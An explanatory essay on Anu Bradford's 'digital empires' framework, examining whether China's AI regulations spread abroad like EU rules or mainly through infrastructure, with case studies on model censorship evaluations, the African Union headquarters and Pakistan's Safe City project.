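# Anu Bradford on whether China's AI regulatory model spreads abroad

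## What are Bradford's three digital empires?

Anu Bradford is a law professor at Columbia University who studies how governments regulate the global economy. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she described how rules that the European Union (EU) writes for its own market come to govern business far outside it. *Digital Empires* (2023) compares how the EU, the United States and China regulate technology. Bradford argues that each has its own model of digital regulation and its own kind of influence abroad. She attributes China's influence mainly to the networks, data centres and surveillance systems that Chinese companies build.

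The first book covered only Europe and one way its standards spread abroad. Large technology companies that want European customers must meet European standards, and many apply those standards everywhere because running one product worldwide is often cheaper than running several. Bradford tied this outcome to five conditions, including market size. She told Hendrix (2023) of the website Tech Policy Press that the second book is still about regulation but covers all three of the leading regulatory and technological powers.

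### Three models of regulation

In *Digital Empires*, Bradford uses "empire" as a metaphor, comparing today's digital powers to the informal empires of the twentieth century, which influenced foreign societies without annexing them. A digital empire is a power with the ambition and ability to shape digital life beyond its borders. Each of the three regulates differently at home, and she names each model after what that government tends to prioritize.

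The American model is market-driven. It aims to promote innovation, free speech and a free internet, mostly by limiting government intervention. Bradford singled out Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act when talking to Hendrix. It shields platforms such as YouTube from liability for what their users post.

The Chinese model is state-driven. The government wants to make China the leading technological power and to keep the Communist Party in political control. It pursues the first aim through "Made in China 2025", a ten-year programme of subsidies and state investment in strategic technologies, and the second through the Great Firewall, which filters and blocks foreign websites. For years Beijing regulated its private technology companies lightly, and in return they carried out much of its surveillance and censorship. In late 2020 it began a crackdown on them that included new antitrust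 guidelines, a Data Security Law and a record fine of $2.8 billion for the e-commerce company Alibaba. Bradford sees the crackdown as a change in how the state secures its control of the digital economy.

The European model is rights-driven. It is meant to protect individuals' fundamental rights, preserve democratic institutions and divide the gains from technology more fairly. Its best-known product is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A more recent one, the Digital Services Act, makes large platforms accountable for the content they host.

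These labels describe central tendencies, and Bradford concedes plenty of exceptions. For example, American venture capital helped build China's technology giants. In an interview with the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), she said that Beijing takes consumer protection seriously, and that its data protection law follows the GDPR but exempts state surveillance. Leblond (2024), reviewing *Digital Empires* in the *World Trade Review*, counts her recognition that the models overlap among the book's strengths. But if every model contains some of the others, one cannot tell which label fits just by listing a government's laws. Bradford claims that when aims conflict, Washington leans towards the market, Beijing towards the state and Brussels towards the individual. Checking this requires looking at cases where those aims conflict.

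She also distinguishes vertical battles, between governments and the technology companies they try to regulate, from horizontal battles, between governments over whose norms and values will prevail. The two affect each other, as when American lawmakers hesitate to restrain their own companies partly because they fear falling behind China.

### Three kinds of power abroad

Bradford describes each empire as having its own way of extending its influence abroad. She gives her fullest short account of this in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, which she drew from the book.

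American influence works through the private power of companies whose products people abroad use every day. Those products carry American assumptions about speech and markets. Meta's WhatsApp had two billion users in 180 countries when Bradford wrote.

China exerts influence through infrastructure power. Chinese firms with varying ties to the state build 5G networks and data centres and supply surveillance systems. Much of this work falls under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative.

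European influence is regulatory and can spread in two ways. In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies extend EU rules to their operations worldwide, as Meta did when it chose to offer GDPR protections to all of its then 2.2 billion users. In the de jure Brussels Effect, foreign governments write similar rules into their own law. Bradford counts nearly 150 countries with privacy laws, most of which resemble the European one.

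A country need not choose between these empires. Bradford told Hendrix that each contributes "a different layer", so one country may have American platforms running over Chinese networks under European-style law. The word "empire" seems to me a poor fit for this arrangement because it suggests exclusive possession, but the overlap makes her scheme more plausible as a description.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Such layering sits badly with the word 'empire', which suggests exclusive possession, but it makes the scheme more plausible as a description."]

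Bradford describes the Chinese case loosely. Her book has a chapter called "Exporting China's Digital Authoritarianism through Infrastructure", and in the Knight essay she writes both that Chinese firms are building networks abroad and that governments are emulating China's regulatory model. These are different events, and to tell them apart you need to know what China's AI rules contain.

### What China's AI rules contain

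China has regulated AI one type of service at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads the work, usually with other ministries.

| Rules on | In force | Main duties of providers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | File the algorithm, assess its security, promote approved content, let users switch personalisation off |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | 10 January 2023 | Label content that could mislead, verify users' identities, review inputs and outputs |
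| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Keep output within the law and official values, assess security, file the algorithm |
| Labelling of AI content | 1 September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one; platforms must check for both |
| Human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Assess safety and report before launch and at set numbers of users |

Filing works like a public register. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, a provider has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and other details. If the papers are complete, the regulator issues a number within 30 working days, and the provider must display it. The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities",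 roughly those that could sway opinion or move people to act together. These services must also undergo a security assessment, and the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI use the same test.

That trigger is good evidence for Bradford's label. The Chinese test is whether a service can influence the public, while the draft European AI Act of 2023, as she described it, singled out systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities or could lead to discrimination in jobs and public benefits.

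The rules on content support the same conclusion. Recommendation services must display material that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, require providers to review both user inputs and the resulting outputs. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also in AGORA, go further by regulating the model itself. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for instance by training it further.

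The deep synthesis rules introduced labelling, and the 2025 measures specify how to do it. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which users can see or hear, from implicit labels in a file's metadata, which identify the provider and the item. Platforms that distribute content must check for this metadata and tell viewers that an item is, may be, or is suspected of being AI-generated. A user may request a copy without the explicit label if the service explains the user's duties and keeps a log for at least six months. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a mandatory technical standard accompanies the measures.

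Some provisions in these texts serve purposes other than censorship. The 2022 rules forbid unreasonable price discrimination by algorithm and require platforms to protect the pay and rest of the workers they dispatch. Providers of face- and voice-editing tools must prompt users to get the consent of the person depicted. Developers of generative AI must take steps against discrimination in training data and design. A government with no interest in Chinese political doctrine could borrow any of these clauses. However, the final 2022 text dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

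China's 2026 additions to its AI rules cover more than content. Regulators issued measures on the ethical review of AI activities on 20 March, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed in April and took effect in July. Providers of these services must file safety assessments with provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* attributes the change to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, which the earlier rules on content, algorithms and data hardly addressed. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2*, reports a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers are liable for harm from generative AI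 software only if they are at fault.

China actively enforces its AI rules. In September, People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported official figures for a national campaign that removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures count enforcement actions and don't measure how well companies comply.

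The scope of China's rules matters as much to their influence abroad as their content. The generative AI measures cover services to the public in mainland China and exclude research and products that the mainland public cannot use. If a foreign service reaches that public and breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the December 2025 draft on human-like services also did not cover products for overseas users. The generative AI measures encourage China to take part in writing international rules, but they do not require Chinese companies to follow the domestic ones abroad.

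### Bradford on the race to regulate AI

Bradford applied her scheme to AI in "The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023, when the generative AI measures were still a draft. She argued that Beijing had a particular reason to act early. Facial recognition helps the state watch its citizens, but a chatbot can produce text that the censors have not foreseen. Beijing therefore subsidises AI while holding its developers responsible for forbidden content.

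Bradford thought the Chinese model was gaining ground abroad because authoritarian governments saw it as a way to combine innovation with political control. But China trailed the United States in generative AI, partly, she argued, because censorship limited the data available for training, and governments that admired the model might conclude that control hinders innovation. She was judging the technology of mid-2023, and her argument weakens if the gap between the two countries narrows.

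She expected more of Europe. She called its approach a possible "Goldilocks" alternative between American permissiveness and Chinese restriction, and named Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea among the governments moving towards European digital rules. She also expected the AI Act to bind developers outside Europe who wanted to train on European data. She saw signs that the United States might accept regulation and work with the EU. By August 2025, however, Bradford (2025) was describing an American retreat from AI governance that gave China and other autocracies an opening to promote their digital norms.

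In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Bradford names countries that are borrowing Europe's rules and describes how companies spread them. She also discusses China's domestic rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but she names no government that has copied them. Her examples of China's influence abroad are surveillance technology and other infrastructure.

### Rules, conduct and technology

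The text of rules, the conduct of companies and technology could therefore each spread from China, and each would leave different evidence. The text of rules spreads when another government writes something like the Chinese labelling measures into its own law. Company conduct spreads when a developer keeps the labels or content filters required in China in its product for users elsewhere, though no local law requires them. Technology spreads when, for example, a city buys a Chinese camera network with facial recognition and adopts practices that the equipment makes possible, such as tracking people through the streets.

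Any of these can happen without the others. A government might buy the cameras but pass a privacy law modelled on the GDPR, or it might copy the labelling rules but exclude Chinese suppliers. A country that buys equipment from Huawei, the Chinese network builder, may or may not have adopted any Chinese rules.

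## Could China's AI rules spread the way European rules do?

*The Brussels Effect* sets out five conditions under which one government's rules come to bind companies around the world without any treaty or threat. Bradford derived them from the European case but thinks they would hold for any government. Interviewed for Columbia Law School's *Anu Bradford Analyzes ‘The Brussels Effect’ in Her Groundbreaking New Book*, she described the subject as "when and how a single jurisdiction can rule the world" and asked what it would take for Beijing to do so.

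### The five conditions

Bradford (2014) used REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to illustrate the theory in *Exporting Standards*. Suppose an American company makes a face cream with an ingredient that REACH restricts.

The first condition is market size. The company has to want European customers enough to change its recipe, which depends on how much it sells in Europe, how easily it could sell the cream elsewhere and what the change would cost. The EU then had 500 million consumers, many of them affluent, and few producers could afford to give them up. But even a large market has little influence on companies that barely sell there. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean carmakers but hardly affected American ones, who sold almost nothing in Europe.

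The EU also needs regulatory capacity, which includes the authority to keep products that break its rules off the market and officials who understand chemicals. It needs the political will to write strict rules too, because a company that satisfies the strictest regulator usually satisfies the lenient ones as well. Bradford associates this will with wealth, since rich countries can better afford to protect consumers at some cost to their companies' profits. She also points to the precautionary principle, which lets the EU act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has measured a risk precisely.

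The fourth condition is that the rules apply to inelastic targets, meaning people or things that will not move away to escape them. The cosmetics company can relocate its factory, but European shoppers stay in Europe, and the company can sell to them only if its cream complies. Capital is more mobile, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial centre.

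Under these four conditions, the company will sell a compliant cream in Europe, but it could still sell the old recipe in Ohio. The fifth condition, non-divisibility, determines whether it does. If making two recipes costs more than the old ingredient saves, the company will sell the European version everywhere. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to comply with REACH, and Dow announced that its entire chemical production would comply.

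A company may be unable to split its business for legal or technical reasons, as well as because of cost. A merger cannot go ahead in one country and fail in another, so the EU's veto stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell for $42 billion after American authorities had approved the deal. At the time of the article, Google found it technically hard to separate European data from the rest. Where splitting is easy, companies follow a rule only where it applies. For example, film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and multinationals pay different minimum wages in different countries.

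### From company conduct to foreign law

The sale of the European recipe in Ohio is an example of the de facto Brussels Effect, which can lead to the de jure one. The American company has paid to reformulate and now competes at home against rivals that sell only there and have paid nothing, so it has a reason to lobby Washington for the European rule. Bradford notes that this second step often doesn't happen, and that much of global business follows European rules while other countries keep their own.

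Governments may also copy a law without any company asking them to. Bradford (2021) writes in *The European Union in a globalised world* that EU laws are detailed, available in many languages and accompanied by offers of technical help, which suits countries with few experienced regulators. She adds that governments are comfortable copying the EU only when their own citizens think well of the EU.

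This second route matters for China because it does not depend on the five conditions. A government could use China's labelling measures as a template even if no foreign company had ever followed them.

### What Bradford says about China

In *The Future of the Brussels Effect*, the last chapter of her 2020 book, Bradford expects China's rise to gradually erode the EU's relative market power. According to Patrin's (2021) review, *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, she concluded that neither China nor any other country yet met the criteria for displacing Europe.

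Bradford gave her reasons in the 2021 interview. She said Beijing had chosen to export its standards by building infrastructure. If it wanted to follow Europe instead, the five conditions would give it "a clear roadmap", provided it truly opened its markets to foreign companies. Even then, she expected the change to take a long time, because she thought regulatory capacity depended on income per head and Chinese consumers did not yet spend enough to care about protective rules as Europeans do.

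All of this predates China's AI rules of 2022 to 2026, so applying it to them requires inference. Bradford's doubts about capacity and political will seem less warranted for AI than for consumer goods, because the Cyberspace Administration already enforces its AI rules on a large scale. China's content rules also come from the party's interest in political control and owe little to demand from prosperous consumers, so they don't depend on rising incomes.

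The fourth condition also seems to hold. An AI company that moves its office to Singapore still falls under the generative AI measures if it serves the mainland public. The comparison with Europe is more difficult for market size and non-divisibility.

### A large market that few foreign developers can enter

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks Bradford passes over an obvious question. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, he asks why Chinese rules should not spread faster than European ones, given the size of China's consumer market. He calls this possible spread of Chinese rules through market size a "Beijing Effect". China is the largest trading power and makes about 35% of the world's manufactured goods. German companies invested some $11 billion there in 2023. By February 2024 only ten European countries had banned Huawei's 5G equipment, despite an intense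 American campaign against it.

Some of these facts support his objection better than others. Bradford's first condition concerns how much foreigners sell to China, which China's share of manufacturing does not measure. European governments were reluctant to give up Huawei as a supplier, which shows dependence on Chinese technology but is little evidence about Chinese rules. German investment is better evidence, because a carmaker that earns much of its profit in China has reason to follow Chinese law.

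Foreign AI developers, by contrast, are largely shut out of the mainland market, and a company with few Chinese users loses little by ignoring Chinese rules. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* attributes Europe's influence largely to its relatively open markets and to the fact that the EU imports more digital services than anyone else. Huq's objection would become much stronger if China opened its market.

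Huq also observes that companies can now easily detect where a user is and offer a different product there. He cites a report by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, which found that many firms already make separate versions for China. He uses this against Bradford's claims about Europe, but it is at least as strong an objection to the Beijing Effect he himself describes. For example, a German carmaker can install one voice assistant in cars sold in Chengdu and another in cars sold in Munich.

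### Strict about what?

In Bradford's theory, companies follow the strictest rule everywhere because complying with it does no harm in other markets. A face cream made without an ingredient that Europe restricts is still legal in Ohio, and customers there may even prefer it. The same reasoning applies to some Chinese AI rules. A developer that tests its training data for discrimination or labels synthetic video does not make its product worse for a user in Brazil.

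Political content is different, because a chatbot that will not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is a worse product for nearly everyone outside China. Governments also cannot be ranked on a single scale from lenient to strict on political content, since each censor wants different things suppressed. Another authoritarian government might welcome China's methods of control but have no use for a model that upholds China's "Core Socialist Values".

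Bradford called China's rules on online speech more stringent than Europe's, but she explained that technology companies don't adopt them elsewhere because their customers find Chinese digital authoritarianism unacceptable. This qualifies the theory, since strictness helps a rule spread only if foreign customers accept the result.

### One model for everyone

The generative AI measures cover only services to the mainland public, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) also notes, so they leave a Chinese developer free to do as it likes abroad. The rules could still spread if companies do not find it worthwhile to make two versions, as can happen with REACH, which does not apply to creams sold in Ohio either.

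A Chinese developer might train a language model to satisfy the domestic content rules and then publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone can download to run the model. Training a second, uncensored model would cost extra. If the developer releases the same weights to everyone, users abroad also get the behaviour it trained in for the Chinese market. This looks like what Bradford means by non-divisibility.

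The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how much of this behaviour reaches users of a model released in November 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports agreement of about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic.

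The weights were the same in every language, so a developer can ship one product worldwide that behaves differently for different audiences. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the law. Moonshot may have concentrated its political training on Chinese, or the model may have absorbed official positions from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. NIST found a broader problem in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it tested for comparison. The two evaluations used different sets of questions, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Both come from an agency of China's main rival, though the low figures for Moonshot outside Chinese are some evidence against a hostile bias.

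Other companies can also build on a Chinese model without keeping its politics. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a technique called distillation. It then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. DeepSeek's model refused sensitive questions or softened the answers in China's favour. It answered a question about the detention of Uyghurs by denying there was evidence that the camps existed, while the distilled model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

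CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship failed to carry over. It also has a commercial interest in distillation, although Albergotti reports that the models it sells do not derive from Chinese ones. Still, the result points to a difference between software and cosmetics, because a company with the right skills can retrain or distil a model, but a shopper cannot take an ingredient out of a face cream. A customer in San Francisco may therefore be able to split the product cheaply even if doing so would be expensive for the developer in Beijing.

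Anyone who runs the original model unchanged gets whatever slant remains, but this falls well short of a Chinese version of the de facto Brussels Effect. European rules change how foreign companies behave, whereas here the only company following Chinese rules is Chinese. Users abroad also receive just one product of those rules, since the filing duty, the security assessment and the provider's legal responsibility apply only in China.

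### Europe has the same problem

Like Huq, Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in her review of *Digital Empires* that digital services are easy to split by country. She grants that hardware follows Bradford's logic, since Apple changed to USB-C worldwide after the EU acted against its proprietary connector. But a platform can reconfigure its service for one region at fairly low cost. Cohen (2024), in *Who’s Rulin’ Who?*, found that the GDPR had not produced meaningful changes in privacy policies for people outside Europe. The large platforms subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires them to open up to competitors, were making those changes for European users only.

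Cohen's account is hard to reconcile with one of Bradford's favourite examples, Meta's decision to offer GDPR protections to all its users. Cohen and Bradford may both be right, since a company can announce new privacy settings for everyone and still collect data much as it did before.

Bradford anticipated at least part of this objection. In 2014 she wrote that technology companies might one day find a way to separate their services by country, and her 2020 book accepted that EU rulings against Google and Microsoft had changed their conduct only within Europe. *The Future of the Brussels Effect* lists cheaper customisation among the threats to European influence. The objection does not refute her theory, which always made non-divisibility a condition, but it does weaken her predictions for digital services.

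Whether an AI rule spreads probably depends a good deal on the stage at which it applies. Rules on training data affect the model itself, and few developers will want to train a large model twice. Developers can more easily vary labels, warnings and user registration between countries, because these are part of the service built around the model. If that is right, European and Chinese rules on training are the most likely to spread through company conduct. China's measures contain several such rules, including Article 7, which requires developers to use data from lawful sources and to improve that data's accuracy and diversity.

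The EU has meanwhile become less certain of its own rules. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* (Decarolis, June 2026) described an EU trying to simplify its digital rules while Beijing promoted a state-centred model of data governance. Europe's market is as large as before, but its political will has weakened, and companies have little reason to redesign anything to meet duties that do not yet apply.

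Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, sees a further obstacle. Many governments now want national AI companies, control over their data, and models trained on their own languages and cultures. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok considers the effect less apparent for AI than it was for social media and online shopping, partly for these reasons. A country building its own AI industry has less reason to adopt rules from abroad, including those of the EU or China.

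### Whose text do foreign laws borrow?

The clearest example of European AI rules spreading abroad is a law that the US state of Colorado passed in May 2024. Like the AI Act, it sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and imposes duties in advance. The White House had earlier proposed a different approach, built around a list of individual rights. Huq concludes that Colorado modeled its law on the AI Act. The law's timing and structure fit that conclusion, but they don't prove that the drafters worked from the European text.

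Bradford regards California's privacy law as strongly influenced by the GDPR. Cohen disagrees, relying on work by three other legal scholars. Despite its resemblance to the GDPR, the California law differs in three major ways: Californians must opt out if they do not want companies to share their data, they have no enforceable right to limit its collection, and their regulator cannot require companies to design products with privacy in mind.

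Poorer countries seem to borrow often from Europe, at least in privacy law. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that GDPR-style rules have raised costs for local firms there, and urges those countries to look for alternatives to EU-style harmonisation on AI. The think tank opposes such rules and so has reason to overstate their reach, but it would have little to criticise if few governments had adopted them.

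The evidence that China influences foreign legislation is weaker. Cohen calls China more of a pioneer than Bradford acknowledges, because it was early to require labels on AI-generated content and quality control of training data, and both ideas are now under serious debate elsewhere. But this doesn't show that other countries are copying China. Deepfakes worry governments everywhere, and labels are a fairly obvious response. The EU's AI Act also has transparency duties, so a third country that requires labels could have taken the idea from the EU, China or neither.

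A foreign law would be better evidence of Chinese influence if it included a feature found only in China's rules, such as a requirement that developers register any algorithm able to influence public opinion, or the exception for users who request unlabelled copies. A record of officials consulting the Chinese text while drafting the law would be even better evidence.

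## Why does Bradford say China exports infrastructure instead of rules?

Bradford thinks most of China's digital influence abroad comes from the sale of infrastructure, and that one sale tends to lead to another.

### How a sale becomes dependence

In her Knight essay, Bradford describes a process that begins when a Chinese company builds a country's 5G network or data centres, or supplies its police with surveillance equipment. That equipment works readily with later Chinese products, and Chinese vendors can usually maintain it, so the buyer has a practical reason to buy from them again. As more countries buy, the equipment's technical standards become defaults that other manufacturers must accommodate. Buyers come to rely on Chinese supply chains, and this reliance may give Beijing influence over the buyers. Authoritarian governments also gain tools for watching and censoring their citizens.

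The first sale is often easy because the prices are low and Chinese banks lend the money. Yap (2019), in *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise*, estimated for the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese state offered Huawei up to $75 billion in support as it grew. Analysts and customers told the newspaper that this helped Huawei undercut its rivals by about 30%. Two state lenders, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, also offered Huawei's customers more than $30 billion in credit over two decades. Huawei replied that customers had seldom drawn more than a tenth of the Development Bank's credit line. Other governments help their exporters too, but Huawei's government grants in the five years to 2018 were 17 times as large as Nokia's.

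Bradford adds that democratic countries have offered no alternative to the Digital Silk Road. A poor country that worries about Chinese spying may still prefer a Chinese network to none.

The later steps are less certain than the first. If Huawei's equipment follows an international standard, a buyer can in principle add equipment from Ericsson. Dependence is probably greater where one supplier controls the whole system, as may happen with the software that runs a city's cameras.

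### Standards are a kind of rule

China has also tried to shape technology standards. Bradford describes a concerted effort to place Chinese nationals in leading positions in the international bodies that set them, which gives Chinese companies, and indirectly their government, more say over new technologies. Cohen opens her review with an example from the International Telecommunication Union, where China sought approval for a Huawei standard as the next version of the protocol that carries data across the internet.

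A technical standard resembles a regulation in that a manufacturer that ignores it may be unable to sell compatible products. In *The Beijing Effect* (2021), law scholars Erie and Streinz argue that foreign companies have little wish to apply Chinese data law worldwide but have an interest in common technical standards, because their products must work with Chinese products. This is fairly close to the commercial logic of the Brussels Effect. But a standard for 5G signals doesn't determine what a chatbot may say or who must label a synthetic video, so its spread would not bring China's AI rules with it.

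Bradford also writes that several governments have emulated China's censorship and surveillance, and gives two reasons why they might. Beijing can pass and enforce rules with little resistance from companies, and China's growth suggests that political control need not hold back technology. She also sees imitation in Washington's turn to subsidies, export controls and attempts to restrict TikTok. None of that required Chinese equipment, so even in her account, the contrast between exporting infrastructure and exporting rules is one of degree. Still, the examples that follow her claim about emulation are Pakistan's choice of Huawei as a supplier and a memorandum that Malaysia signed with the company, which are weak evidence that either country copied a rule.

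### Spying claims in Addis Ababa

Bradford's best-known case is the headquarters of the African Union in Ethiopia. The Chinese government paid for the $200 million complex, and Huawei supplied most of its computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years. A computer scientist at the organisation had noticed the traffic in January 2017, according to New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). Security experts then found microphones in the desks and walls.

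Le Monde relied on unnamed sources inside the African Union, and governments and officials denied the story. China's ambassador called it "ridiculous and preposterous". The head of the African Union's commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, told reporters he had seen no evidence of espionage in the building (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). However, the Financial Times published its own confirmation of the hack within days.

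Even if the story is true, Huawei's role is unclear. New America found no public evidence of a backdoor, a flaw planted deliberately to give someone access to a system. Chinese intelligence could have broken in without the company's help, and Huawei said any leak did not come from its technology. Le Monde also reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British intelligence had spied on the African Union's communications in 2009 and 2010.

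The case is about access to data, and no African law changed because of it. It offers some evidence about dependence, but that evidence is mixed. The African Union loosened its ties to the supplier by buying new servers and refusing Chinese offers to configure them. But it also kept the discovery quiet for a year, which the researcher Mailyn Fidler took as a sign that African leaders feared for their relationship with China.

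Some leaders seem not to have minded the risk of spying. Ethiopia's prime minister said there was nothing to spy on. Bradford quotes Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, saying much the same about his country, and finds it unsurprising that Malaysia had signed a memorandum with Huawei on public security and smart cities in 2017. The dates don't fit that explanation, because Mahathir only returned to office in May 2018, after defeating the government that signed it. The case does suggest that Malaysia's interest in Huawei continued after the change of government. But a memorandum of understanding is normally a statement of intent, so it is weaker evidence of dependence than a purchase would be, and it is no evidence of whether Malaysia adopted Chinese rules.

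### Pakistan's loan paid for cameras

Bradford writes that Pakistan got a loan of $124.7 million from the Export-Import Bank of China, with most of the interest forgiven, in return for choosing Huawei as its 5G supplier. The article she cites, by Yap, instead describes a surveillance system that Huawei proposed for Islamabad in the summer of 2009, a decade before commercial 5G. Pakistan lacked the money, and the bank offered the loan on condition that Pakistan consider no other supplier. Bhutta (2025), in *ECC flays ministry over court appeal*, puts the value of this "Safe City" contract at $124.719 million, of which the Chinese loan covered $118.549 million.

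This error affects her argument because many later purchases depend on a national 5G network, whereas a camera system serves one city and is easier to replace. The loan terms still support what she says about Chinese finance, since Pakistan gave up the chance to compare suppliers in order to get the loan.

The deal also conflicted with Pakistani law, which required competitive bidding. Khan (2012) reported in *Non-transparent* that the Supreme Court cancelled the project in August 2012 and ordered the government to restart procurement. The judges cited an official estimate that the project was worth $72 million, well below the contract price. The government asked for a review, and its lawyer argued that the court could not annul an agreement between two states, according to The Express Tribune's *Safe City Project* (2012). This is the closest the case comes to Chinese influence over law,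 because the government was using a deal with Beijing as grounds for escaping its own procurement rules, although it was not adopting any Chinese ones.

The government later revived the project, and Huawei completed it in 2016. Dawn described plans for nearly 2,000 cameras, 500 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and facial recognition software. The finished system gave the state less control than those plans suggest. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* reports that a legislative committee found half the cameras out of order. Recorded crime in Islamabad rose by 33% in 2018, although one year's figures are not enough to tell whether the cameras made any difference.

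The loan then expired before the final inspection, leaving Huawei's last payment of $6.17 million outstanding, and the Chinese bank refused an extension. In 2023 the Islamabad High Court ruled that the Interior Ministry had delayed payment without justification. The ministry appealed and lost, and Bhutta reports that a cabinet committee approved the money more than a year later. Pakistan's courts had ruled against Huawei's contract in 2012 and for its payment claim in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese legal control.

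Pakistan's internet filtering is better evidence that Chinese practices spread with Chinese equipment. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the current version of the national firewall to China. Geedge Networks supplied it, according to Profit's *Amnesty unveils global tech firms that enable Pakistan’s mass surveillance* (2025), which notes that observers often describe the product as a commercial version of China's Great Firewall. A subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned group shipped the hardware.

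But Pakistan was filtering the internet before it bought the Chinese system, so it did not learn the practice from China. It built the first version of the firewall with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Both versions used American hardware to copy and inspect traffic, and a French company supplied licensing software for the Chinese system. Pakistan's switch from Sandvine to a Chinese supplier also shows that a country can stop depending on a vendor, which in this case benefited China.

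### How much choice do buyers have?

Erie and Streinz agree with Bradford that China influences data governance largely through infrastructure and is unlikely to reproduce the Brussels Effect. Their "Beijing Effect" combines three processes: governments imitate China's approach to data, Chinese companies and officials shape technical standards, and Chinese companies build digital infrastructure abroad. The term does not refer to Chinese rules spreading through market size. All three processes involve some push from China, but Erie and Streinz consider demand from host countries more important, and they give it more weight than Bradford does.

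Much of that demand is for "data sovereignty", or government control over data within a country's borders. China pursues it partly through data localisation, which requires companies to store certain data inside the country. Other governments may find this attractive without any pressure from Beijing.

Erie and Streinz therefore reject the usual account of "digital authoritarianism", a term Bradford uses freely. In that account, China exports its system of control along with its technology. They object that scholars do not agree on what the "China model" is, and that its workings depend on a party and a history no other country shares. They also deny that undemocratic governments are interchangeable, or that a country borrowing from China simply copies what it gets.

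Their evidence comes from documents and from interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. They found that Pakistan's emerging data rules lack adequate safeguards and, like China's, put national security ahead of privacy. The resemblance is evidence of influence, but Pakistan also had security reasons of its own. ISDP (2026), a Swedish think tank, describes how officials present telecoms and surveillance projects in Balochistan as protection against insurgents, who have attacked Chinese workers there. China and Pakistan both have an interest in those systems, whether or not they share an ideology.

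Erie and Streinz argue that host countries have less choice later on. They call data sovereignty "illusory" for most developing countries, because a government that wants to control its data must also control the infrastructure, and Chinese companies under varying degrees of Communist Party influence supply much of it. A country can close its data off from everyone else and still be exposed to China. How well it resists depends on its own laws and institutions.

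"Illusory" may be too strong a word. The African Union replaced its servers, and Data Center Dynamics reports that the authority running Lahore's Huawei camera system found undisclosed Wi-Fi transmitters in the equipment cabinets and removed them. But both buyers found the problem only after installation, which supports the more modest claim that owning equipment does not guarantee control of it.

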